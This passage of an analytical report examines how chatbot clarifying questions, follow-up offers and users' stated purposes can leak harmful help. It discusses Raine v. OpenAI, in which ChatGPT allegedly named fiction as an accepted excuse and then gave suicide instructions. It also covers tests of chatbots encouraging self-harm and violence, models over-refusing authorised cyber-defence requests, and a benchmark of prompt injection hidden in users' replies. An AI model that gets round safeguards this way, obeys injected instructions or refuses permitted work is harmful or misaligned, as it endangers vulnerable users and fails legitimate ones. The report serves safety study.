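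The random-prompt columns are the better guide to ordinary use, but they probably still overstate how often harmful replies occur, because the instructions came from subjects where a risky reply was plausible. The bar for harm also seems low in places. In one worked example, a user asks about renewing a passport, and the highest-scoring prompt draws a reply that mentions the user's home city, which is unsettling but far from a dangerous option. The benchmark also counts biased generalisations about groups of people, which have little to do with the leaks in this report. The relevant finding is that models often go beyond a harmless request in ways their safety training misses.

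A clarifying question can contain the same guess as speculative advice, even though asking what the user wants seems to make guessing unnecessary. For example, a model that asks "Do you want to earn more by working longer hours, or by taking a big risk?" is still guessing at which options the user might want.

### "Would you like…?"

Many chatbots end their answers by offering to do more. Such an offer is a question about what the user wants, but the assistant asks it after answering, when it no longer needs the information. The best-known count of these offers comes from *Fake Friend* (2025), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. The group set up ChatGPT accounts for three fictional 13-year-olds and wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders, and drugs and alcohol. It then sent each prompt 20 times to GPT-4o through the developer API.

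Researchers labelled the 1,200 replies by hand and judged 638 of them (53%) harmful. Of the harmful replies, 297 (47%) also suggested a follow-up. The researchers say that some of these suggestions encouraged the user to go further into a harmful subject, so at most 47% of the harmful replies made a dangerous suggestion. The report doesn't give the rate of follow-up suggestions in harmless replies, so it's impossible to tell whether ChatGPT made them more often on dangerous subjects or just as often on any subject.

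In the conversations on the three accounts, the testers accepted ChatGPT's suggested next step when it looked likely to produce new harmful content. Accepting a suggestion saves the user from having to think of the next request or put it into words, which may be the hardest part for a frightened or ashamed teenager. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of these exchanges and found, in a report carried by PBS, that the chatbot typically gave warnings followed by detailed, personalised plans. OpenAI replied that its work on such conversations was continuing.

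The group's next test compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on 120 prompts each. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports 63 harmful replies from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o, a gap that could easily be chance. GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, and that gap is too large to be chance. At 99%, the offer looks like a stylistic habit that the model applies to everything rather than a response to danger.

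GPT-4o's figures of 47% in the first test and 9% in the second are hard to reconcile. The two tests may have used different versions or counted differently. In the first test, 45 of the 60 prompts produced a harmful reply in the ordinary app, but only 36 did so through the API, even with 20 attempts each. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which ran 56 long conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, also found large differences between the API and the chat interface. Tests through the API may therefore not reflect what teenagers see.

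An offer can also lead the user away from harm. In an exchange quoted in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, ChatGPT gave a dangerous diet plan and then offered to write a safer one. A count of follow-ups does not distinguish this offer from an offer to make the plan stricter.

Evidence from 2026 shows chatbots encouraging harm unprompted, but there seems to be no comparable count of closing offers. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reported that the same group and CNN tested ten chatbots with accounts posing as 13-year-old boys, and found that eight would help plan violent attacks. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reported that Character.AI also encouraged violence without prompting in seven cases.

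Closing offers should be one of the easier leaks to fix, because an honest user who doesn't get one loses at most a convenient idea. Removing a clarifying question can leave that user with the wrong answer. After an answer on a sensitive subject, a model could stop, offer only a safer direction, or ask an open question such as "What else would help?"

### When the option is already public

One objection is that naming a public option seems to give away nothing, because anyone can look it up. Amazon made a version of this argument in court, saying that a seller has no such duty when a product's danger is "obvious or known".

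A suggestion that names only public information can still save the user a search, which makes it an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. Suppose a library visitor is looking for a mill owner's letters, which are in one of 1,000 boxes on open shelves, and needs ten minutes to look through each box. Finding the letters takes about 83 hours on average. If the librarian asks, "Do you mean the green box or the black one?" and the letters are in one of those, the search takes an average of 15 minutes. With only four boxes on the shelves, the same question saves ten minutes. The boxes are public in both cases, so the value of the hint depends on how many places there are to look.

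How much a hint helps also depends on how much work remains. If reading the letters takes another hour, the hint removes nearly all the work. If they are in a cipher that takes 2,000 hours to break, it removes about 4%. Naming a well-known route to a difficult weapon is probably closer to the second case. The novices in the laboratory trial described earlier had much more than a name and still did no better. The first case is closer when a person could act on the name the same day with things from a shop.

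Naming an option also signals that it works. A search engine leaves the reader to sort serious pages from nonsense, but an assistant that names two possibilities seems to vouch for both. A shop's "frequently bought together" label adds the apparent approval of other customers. This signal matters little when everyone already knows that the option works, and most to someone who has seen an idea mentioned and doubts it.

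These calculations assume a person who will keep searching until they succeed, but people in a crisis often won't. In another separate opinion in the Washington case, Justice Mungia cited research that many people who attempt suicide realise immediately afterwards that they do not want to die. Justice Mungia also noted that all four of those who died had sought help or otherwise shown that they wanted to stop the poisoning. For someone in crisis, an hour of searching may be long enough for the impulse to pass or for a relative to come home. A suggestion that removes that delay can do serious harm even if all the information in it is already published.

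An assistant should still name some dangers. A parent who asks what to lock away at home needs the names of dangerous items, and withholding them fails the parent without hiding anything from a determined misuser. But the parent asked for a list of dangers, and the case for naming them is much weaker when the user has asked about something else.

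## A question that named an accepted purpose: Raine v. OpenAI

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT allegedly revealed its own rules to a suicidal teenager by telling him which purpose would get him an answer, whereas the search suggestion in the Amazon cases allegedly revealed a use for a product to shoppers.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for homework, and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC wrote. It quotes the chats selectively, and OpenAI disputes its account.

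### The exchange

By 21 March 2025, according to the complaint, Adam was asking ChatGPT about a method of suicide. ChatGPT answered and told him that if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", he should say so and it could help make the material accurate. It added that if he was asking for personal reasons, "I'm here for that too."

He then asked for something more specific. This time ChatGPT resisted and gave him crisis resources. When he replied that he was building a character, ChatGPT thanked him for clarifying, answered the question "for a character", and allegedly went on to give practical instructions.

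ChatGPT's offer works as a clarifying question, though it has no question mark, because it invites the user to say what the answer is for. The offer was accurate detail for a writer and company for a person in distress, so someone who wanted the detail could see which purpose to claim, whether or not it was true. Edelson PC argues that the offer "taught Adam how to circumvent its safety protocols by claiming creative purposes".

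"Taught" may be too strong. Fiction is a well-known excuse for getting around a chatbot's safeguards, and a teenager who used ChatGPT every day could have picked it up elsewhere. He claimed the purpose only after ChatGPT had named it and then resisted, which fits the lawyers' account but is also what would have happened if he already knew the excuse and hadn't needed it until then.

This is harder to judge because the complaint only summarises the message in which ChatGPT resisted. It quotes Adam's reply as beginning with "No", so he was probably answering a question or an offer in that message. If ChatGPT asked whether he was in danger, he gave a false answer to a good question. If it repeated the offer to help with writing, it had named the accepted purpose twice.

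### Why the claim should have failed

ChatGPT had unusually strong evidence against Adam's stated purpose, although such claims are generally hard for an assistant to judge. Edelson PC says that Adam had told ChatGPT in December that he found the possibility of suicide calming. On 10 March he asked whether it would consider him suicidal, and ChatGPT replied that he was describing suicidal ideation, the clinical term for thoughts of suicide. He later told it that he intended to die that night. ChatGPT's memory feature, which keeps facts about a user between conversations, had recorded that he was 16.

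OpenAI's automated moderation was also scoring his messages, and according to the complaint, it flagged 377 of them for self-harm content over the whole period, 23 with more than 90% confidence. These scores apparently had no effect on whether ChatGPT accepted his explanation. A human who had read the earlier messages would have found a sudden mention of a fictional character hard to believe.

Even if Adam had been writing a story, the answer would not have been justified. A believable scene depends on the characters' feelings, what they say and what happens to the people around them. It rarely needs instructions that a reader could follow. ChatGPT allegedly let an implausible claim change its answer and also gave more than the claimed purpose required. Accepting the claim would have been much less dangerous if ChatGPT had then helped only with the story.

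A tester who scored the offer alone, and not the whole exchange, would miss all this and probably call the offer considerate.

### OpenAI's defence

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI first responded by saying it was "deeply saddened by Mr. Raine's passing". In November 2025 the company filed its formal answer to the court, which is quoted in a news report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI argued that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It pointed out that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on the output as their only source of factual information.

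The alleged exchange is a problem for part of this defence. Under California's standard jury instructions, product misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will struggle to argue that a false claim of writing fiction was unforeseeable if ChatGPT had just invited the user to make it. OpenAI's other arguments don't depend on this point, and a jury could still find that several things contributed to the death.

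OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It added that he had told ChatGPT about repeatedly reaching out to people in his life. The number of referrals is compatible with the family's account, because in this exchange ChatGPT gave crisis resources in one message and the answer it had withheld in the next. That many referrals show that the model often recognised danger, which makes it harder to explain why a single sentence about a character changed its reply.

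The company's objection to the excerpts is stronger. According to The Decoder, the company said the family had cited only selected chats, and it submitted the full transcripts to the court under seal. Those transcripts could show whether Adam had used the fiction excuse before, and what ChatGPT said in the message that the complaint only summarises.

### Where the case stands

In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court joined *Raine* with 11 other California cases against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them together (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases until a judge took over.

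The group has grown since. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that in July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number of suits could double to 50 or more. Swift expected the litigation to last for years. By 1 December, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

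A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can bring strict liability claims, which require proof that the design was defective but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI says it is a service, in which case the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence. Either way, a jury would have to consider whether a chatbot should tell users which explanation it will accept. No jury has yet considered this, and the family's account remains an allegation.

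### Did the offer make a difference?

The offer could have contributed to the death only if Adam got the excuse from it, the excuse got him information he would not otherwise have had, and that information affected what he did.

The complaint is weakest on the middle step. Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT had already discussed several methods with Adam Raine over a period of months, without his claiming to be writing fiction. In the last conversation, he told ChatGPT more or less directly what he intended, and it allegedly continued to help. The fictional character got him past one refusal, but there were very few refusals in their long series of conversations. This limits how much of the harm anyone can attribute to the offer, though it doesn't weaken the family's wider case, which accuses OpenAI of many design failures.

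The timing supports the family on the last step. The complaint says Adam returned to the chat early on 22 March and described an attempt that followed ChatGPT's instructions. He died nearly three weeks later. But he had told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and OpenAI has said its defence will include difficult facts about his mental health. A court can find that a chatbot contributed to a death without finding that the death would never have happened otherwise.

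The case is even weaker evidence of how often such offers occur. Families sue after a death, so a lawsuit can't show how many novelists received the same offer and wrote a better chapter, or how many people in distress received it and chose the second option. The other lawsuits can't show this either, because they allege different failures. In the one Focal News described, a 15-year-old's father says ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted.

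In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so that is about a million people a week. If the model had offered a fictional purpose to one in a thousand of them, a rate invented here for illustration, that would be about a thousand people a week. A behaviour too rare for a small test to detect could therefore still reach many people.

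Ordinary tests of the period would have missed the problem for another reason. On the day the Raines sued, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, published a study in which they put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. They asked each question on its own, so no chatbot could name a purpose that the user then claimed. Ryan McBain, who led the study, told reporters that innocuous conversations "can evolve in various directions", according to Fortune. A better test would search real transcripts, which OpenAI has, for messages in which a chatbot names a purpose, then count how often users claim it and record what they receive.

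### What OpenAI changed

The family blames the exchange partly on changes to OpenAI's written rules. Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT originally refused outright when users asked about self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI told it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. According to the complaint, the rules also barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm, so the model broke them if the complaint's account of the exchange is right.

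On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a post called *Helping people when they need it most*. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the post said the company hoped to refine how it blocks content and make emergency services easier to reach. OpenAI also acknowledged in the post that safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A model might correctly point to a helpline at first, then give an answer that broke the rules after many messages, a pattern that closely matches the family's account.

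Three weeks later, Altman addressed the fictional purpose in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025). He wrote that OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with users under 18, even for creative writing. Adults could still get help with a story that depicts a suicide, but by default ChatGPT should not give anyone instructions for suicide. Under these rules, teenagers gain nothing by claiming to write fiction. Adults can still get help by making that claim, but the help is much less dangerous, provided the model can tell a scene from a set of instructions.

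Under the rule for teenagers, a 17-year-old who is writing honestly about a friend's death loses a useful reader. The rule also depends on knowing the user's age. OpenAI has since introduced parental controls and a system that estimates age. In Adam's case, ChatGPT had allegedly recorded his age already, but it had no rule that used this information.

The company also retrained its models. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of a set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The published result doesn't show how often either version named a purpose that would get a request answered. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, from ChatGPT in February 2026.

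### Asking about suicide directly

Clinical guidance suggests that a chatbot should still ask a suicidal user some questions. The US National Institute of Mental Health advises people who are worried about someone to ask directly whether that person is thinking about suicide. Many people fear that asking will plant the idea, which would make the question a case of naming an option.

In *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (2005), Gould, Marrocco and colleagues tested that fear by surveying 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. They randomly assigned about half to a survey with questions about suicide and the rest to one without. Two days later, every student answered a second survey that included such questions. Of the students who had been asked about suicide in the first survey, 4.7% reported having had suicidal thoughts since then, compared with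 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups were also about equally distressed. Students who had attempted suicide before reported fewer suicidal thoughts if they had been asked about suicide in the first survey.

Other studies have had similar results. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 of them and found no statistically significant rise in suicidal thoughts from asking in any of them. The evidence is limited because the studies mostly measured thoughts and distress, since deaths are too rare to compare in samples of this size. The questions also came from people or questionnaires, which is a different situation from a chatbot asking at two in the morning with nobody to act on the answer. Still, the findings give a developer little reason to keep a model from using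 the word "suicide" with someone who may be at risk.

They don't support ChatGPT's offer, however. If a student answers yes to a screening question, an adult talks to them about their safety; otherwise the survey moves on. Neither answer gets the student information about methods, so nobody has a reason to lie to get it. In the alleged exchange, whether ChatGPT would give the information depended on the answer.

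The evidence doesn't cover naming methods either. Clinicians often ask whether someone has a plan, but they leave the person to describe it, so the question can't introduce a method the person hadn't considered. The World Health Organization advises journalists not to describe methods in reports on suicide, because such reports can lead to imitation. A chatbot can follow both practices by asking plainly about suicidal thoughts without naming methods.

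ChatGPT could have asked Adam, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?", having already decided to give no instructions regardless of his answer. If he had falsely said that he was building a character, ChatGPT could have discussed the character's state of mind without giving him anything dangerous. A real novelist would have faced a blunt question and gone without some technical detail, which seems a minor inconvenience.

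### The cost of refusing

Edelson PC describes the original rule of outright refusal as a clear boundary that OpenAI should have kept. Refusal would have prevented this leak, since ChatGPT would not have named a purpose or given an answer. But Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who had only mentioned how alcohol now affected him and felt watched after ChatGPT refused. Someone thinking about suicide who felt that way might not bring it up again.

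Refusals can also leave harmless questions unanswered. In the RAND study, Gemini was the least likely of the three chatbots to answer directly, and it often declined to give even basic statistics about suicide. A student writing an essay or a worried parent would have had to look elsewhere, though better sources than a chatbot are easy to find for such questions.

A chatbot that withdraws when someone discloses a risk also penalises honesty. In a study of psychotherapy, Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being sent to hospital against their will, and nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced. A chatbot can't commit anyone to hospital, but losing the conversation may matter a great deal to a person who has told nobody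 else. If the honest reply ends the conversation and the fictional one continues it, users have a reason to choose fiction even when they aren't looking for information about methods.

A chatbot can refuse to give information without ending the conversation. Edelson PC calls OpenAI's instructions an "unresolvable contradiction" because ChatGPT had to keep talking about self-harm without reinforcing it. But the two requirements are compatible, and crisis counsellors routinely meet both. They stay on the line and ask about the person's feelings, and they don't explain methods. The instructions were still demanding, and a model trained to be agreeable may have kept the conversation going more reliably than it avoided reinforcing self-harm.

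In the last conversation in the complaint, ChatGPT answered a technical question and then told Adam, "Whatever's behind the curiosity, we can talk about it." This was a better way to ask about purpose than the offer in March, because it was open and named no purpose for him to claim. He answered honestly, and ChatGPT thanked him for being real and allegedly confirmed what he had asked about. The wording of the question hardly mattered by then, because ChatGPT responded warmly but gave him the information whether he told the truth or not.

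## Whether the reply to a clarifying question can be trusted

An assistant that asks why a user wants an answer has to decide how much to trust the reply. If it accepts any explanation, as ChatGPT allegedly did when Adam Raine said he was building a character, asking protects nobody. But honest users gain nothing by explaining themselves if the assistant disregards every reply.

### What honest users gain by explaining

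In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured that benefit with a test called CarryOnBench. They took 398 requests that sound harmful and paired each with an innocent reason for asking. For example, one request is for how to impersonate a celebrity on social media, and the reason is a marketing course. The reasons came from an earlier dataset in which 21 people had judged whether each request was safe in its context.

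The simulated user then sent follow-up messages of seven types. Three clarified the purpose by explaining the reason, asking again with the reason up front, or moving to a related question that suited the reason. Two challenged the model by complaining or rewording the request. The other two were fillers such as "Hmm" and "I see". The researchers fixed the order of the types in advance, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote each message to fit the conversation so far. In a sample, most raters found 82% of the messages natural. Each of the 14 models went through 5,970 conversations and replied two to six times in each. Two thirds of the conversations included at least one clarifying message.

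The users volunteered their reasons, so the test measures what a reply to a clarifying question is worth, not how well models ask.

To score the benefit, the researchers made a checklist for each request, with an average of 18 pieces of information that would serve the innocent purpose. GPT-4o removed any item that could aid misuse, and another model ticked the items that each reply covered. Its ticks agreed with those of two researchers 72% and 79% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 78% of the time. To score safety, GPT-5.2 graded every reply from 1 to 5, where 4 or more meant a violation of usage policies, and each conversation received the grade of its worst reply.

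| Model | Checklist covered by first reply | Covered when the user states the purpose at once | Covered over a conversation with clarification | First replies with a violation | Clarified conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
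| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 24.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

Across all 14 models, the first reply covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist. When the user stated the purpose in the first message, a single reply covered about 25% to 72%, so the models had been withholding information they had. Over a whole conversation with clarification, every model except DeepSeek V3.1 covered more than it did when the user stated the purpose at once.

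That last comparison favors conversation because it compares the combined content of several replies with that of a single reply. In the clarified conversations, the average reply after the first covered only about a third of the checklist, while a single reply averaged 53% when the user stated the purpose in the request. Some of the later replies were answers to "Hmm", which lowers their average, but a user who knows that a request sounds bad probably does better to explain at once. Extra replies without clarification raised coverage by only 5 to 20 points, compared with 24 to 51 points with clarification.

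The type of message also affected the reply. Compared with a model's average reply, a reply to a plain explanation covered 16.4 points more of the checklist and was 0.32 of a grade more harmful. Asking again with the reason up front increased coverage by a similar amount, 14.9 points, but increased harmfulness more than twice as much. Users who complained or reworded their request got less information, and the replies were no safer.

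### What the same words would get a liar

Violations rose for every model, by between 4.3 percentage points (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 55.6 (Qwen3-Next-80B). Part of the rise comes from the scoring, since a conversation with several replies has more chances to contain a bad one. But when Zheng and colleagues separated the two effects, each clarifying message added 0.35 of a grade to the worst reply, while each extra turn added only 0.08. Conversations that began with a firm refusal ended at about the same level of harm as the rest.

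Some of these violations may have been reasonable replies. The judge applied general usage policies, and its instructions did not address the user's real purpose separately, so it could have marked down material that was suitable for a marketing student.

The researchers gave every simulated user a true reason, so the results can't show whether models distinguish honest explanations from false ones. But a model sees only the words, so a misuser who typed the same messages would have received the same replies, including the ones that broke the rules. The last column of the table is therefore a rough measure of what a false explanation could obtain. It is probably an underestimate, because a real misuser would keep steering towards the harmful part, while these users steered away from it.

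### Why a stated purpose is weak evidence

Typing a false purpose is easy, and a misuser who expects the question will have an answer ready. Suppose that 1 asker in 1,000 is a misuser and that the assistant asks everyone what the answer is for. Suppose also that 95% of honest users state a benign purpose, while the rest ignore the question or leave, and that 90% of misusers state one too. Out of a million askers, 949,050 honest users and 900 misusers give a benign purpose. A benign reply therefore lowers the chance that an asker is a misuser from 0.1% to about 0.095% (900 in 949,950).

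The general rule is

odds of misuse after the reply = odds before × (share of misusers who reply this way / share of honest users who reply this way)

Here the fraction is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, whatever the prior odds. If half the people asking about an obscure subject were misusers, a stated purpose would lower the chance that the person asking is a misuser only from 50% to 48.6%.

Silence is slightly better evidence than a reply. In the same example, 50,050 people give no benign purpose, and 100 of them (0.2%) are misusers. That is double the starting rate, but an assistant that refused all 50,050 would turn away about 500 honest users for each misuser it stopped.

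### When asking still helps

The reply is more informative when fewer misusers can give the right one. The figures below are invented, like those above, and use the same starting rate of 1 in 1,000.

| What the assistant relies on | Honest users who pass | Misusers who pass | Chance that someone who passes is a misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| A stated purpose, when most misusers lie | 95% | 90% | 0.095% |
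| A stated purpose, when half the misusers are careless | 95% | 50% | 0.053% |
| Proof that few misusers can produce | 90% | 5% | 0.006% |

Some misusers are careless. Someone who is angry or drunk, or who hasn't considered that a chatbot could refuse, may simply say what they want to do. An open question about purpose gives them the chance to say it, and in the third row this nearly halves the risk among those who pass. A question that names the accepted purpose removes most of this benefit and moves the assistant back to the second row.

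A reply is also more useful when the assistant can compare it with something. Earlier messages may contradict it, as they did in the Raine exchange. A follow-up question about the work can help too. Someone pretending to be a locksmith has to invent details a real one would know, such as what sort of lock is jammed and who called about it, and keep them consistent. Such questions are becoming less useful, since anyone can ask a second AI system for a plausible story. Details that someone outside the conversation can confirm are more reliable.

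An assistant can also use the reply to decide what to include in the answer, without treating it as permission. A marketing student needs to know how fan accounts imitate a celebrity's style and what the platform's rules are. Someone planning a fraud who claims to be a marketing student would get the same material, most of which is no use for fraud. The CarryOnBench checklists suggest that this often works, because they still contained many useful items after GPT-4o removed the risky ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to this approach. Clarification raised its coverage by about 30 points and its violations by only 4.

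### When claiming authority backfires

AI models can be more likely to refuse a request when the user states a legitimate purpose. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests students sent to AI models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work. When a request mentioned this, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, the models refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% when it did not.

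Students may have mentioned their role mainly when a request sounded bad, which would produce the same pattern. To test this, the researchers had a language model rewrite requests without the statement of authority and sent them again. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7% for the same tasks. The description suggests that they rewrote only requests the models had refused the first time. If so, chance explains part of the fall, because resending only refused requests could lower the refusal rate but not raise it.

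The results also call for caution because the three models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) date from 2024, and because the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a sample of 200 replies, this method counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. The most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined a claim of authority with words such as "exploit", is also the least reliable, because the published percentages imply that it rests on only about ten requests.

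Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of authority with attempts to trick them. That association may be sensible under the rule for updating the odds. Their overall figures imply that only about 6% of these honest requests mentioned authority, since people with a right to do something seldom think to say so. If more than 6% of misusers claim authority, the claim raises the odds of misuse. A model that took this into account would be right on average but would still treat a student under attack unfairly.

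This seems to conflict with CarryOnBench, where explanations helped. CarryOnBench tested newer models, which may handle context better. The statements also differed. "I'm on the blue team" claims a right to an answer, while an explanation of what the user is studying tells the model what the answer should include. In both studies users gave this context without being asked, and nobody seems to have tested whether models treat the same statement differently when it answers a question they asked.

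### Checking who is asking

Verified-access programmes move the check out of the conversation. The company examines the applicant first, then gives approved customers a model with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, describes a verification program for security professionals. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because it is dual-use, but qualifying professionals can now apply for one of three tiers of access. The tiers cover the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Applicants need a paid plan, a developer account with billing, or access through a cloud provider, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An earlier version of the terms, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, also required members to let the company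 retain their data, which would allow it to investigate misuse afterwards.

OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that OpenAI had added two tiers, Blue and Red, for defensive work. On 5 November the company announced a more capable model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which describes training it to find exploitable weaknesses while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), an entry in a software directory, a customer needs Daybreak Red access and a further approval for this model. Staff must also log in through their organisation's own identity system with more than one proof of identity, which matters because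 attackers have reason to steal an approved account.

Access to AI help with biology is partly open and partly restricted. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut that model's blocks on biology by about 85% because too many of them stopped harmless work. Anthropic still blocked dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. In May, OpenAI extended access to its separate biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to vetted developers and US government partners who work on defence against biological threats (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the newer version's safeguards.

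With these programmes, revealing which purposes are accepted does almost no harm. Anthropic says publicly that it will help security professionals, so every misuser knows what to claim, but the claim gets them nothing without verification. Verification belongs in the last row of the table of invented figures, where the chance of misuse falls about 18-fold.

No company has published figures showing how close its own programme comes to that row, and the checks establish who someone is more reliably than what they want. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Knowing that someone is a scientist doesn't establish their purpose, so approval can't be the only safeguard. Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access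 for cyber defence*, reported that Anthropic blocks prohibited uses for all members of its cybersecurity programme, however well it has vetted them.

Verification also excludes people. The students in the defence competition had only minutes to respond to an attack, too little time to apply for access, and a hobbyist or a researcher in a poor country may have no employer to vouch for them. All of them can answer a question in the chat immediately, which is its main advantage over a verification programme.

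Who vets the customers also matters. For a short period in June 2026, OpenAI could offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the US government had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI complied but said government approval should not become the long-term default. A company that vets its own customers has a commercial reason to approve them, while a government may have political reasons to favour some applicants.

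### When the reply contains someone else's instructions

An honest user can also pass on a reply that the assistant should not trust. When an AI agent asks for a missing detail, the user may copy the answer from a document that an outsider has altered. The agent may then follow any instructions the outsider hid in that text, an attack that security researchers call *prompt injection*. In a shared work channel, someone else may answer before the user does.

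Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *ASPI*, tested whether asking a clarifying question makes agents more vulnerable to an attacker's instructions. Their benchmark has 728 scenarios in office work, messaging, travel and banking, each with two versions. In one, the agent received a complete instruction, and the attacker's text arrived through a tool, for example in an email the agent opened. In the other, the researchers removed a detail the agent needed, often a date or a recipient, so that it needed to ask. A simulated user then sent a reply containing both the correct detail and the attacker's instruction. The agents asked in 54% to 81% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and the researchers scored the later stages only where the agent had asked.

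| Model | Attack succeeds through a tool, complete instruction | Attack succeeds through a tool, after the agent asks | Attack succeeds through the reply to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 3.7% | 24.3% |
| o3 | 1.8% | 1.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 7.4% | 35.7% |
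| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 12.2% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.9% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 50.9% | 77.3% |

The middle column shows that asking a question did not by itself make most models much more vulnerable to attack. An attack through a tool worked about as well after the question as before it, and less well for DeepSeek V3.2. The large increases in attack success came when the instruction was part of the reply. An agent that has asked for information tends to treat everything in the reply as part of the task. The attacker's instruction was also worded to fit the agent's question, which may account for some of the difference.

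Claude Opus 4.7 appears immune in this table only because the reply came through a tool that the agent used to contact the user. When the same kind of reply came as an ordinary message from the user, the attack succeeded against Opus 4.7 in 58.3% of cases and against Gemini 3 Flash in 85.5%. These high rates are harder to call a failure by the models, since an agent is supposed to do what its user says and has no obvious way to tell that someone else wrote part of the message.

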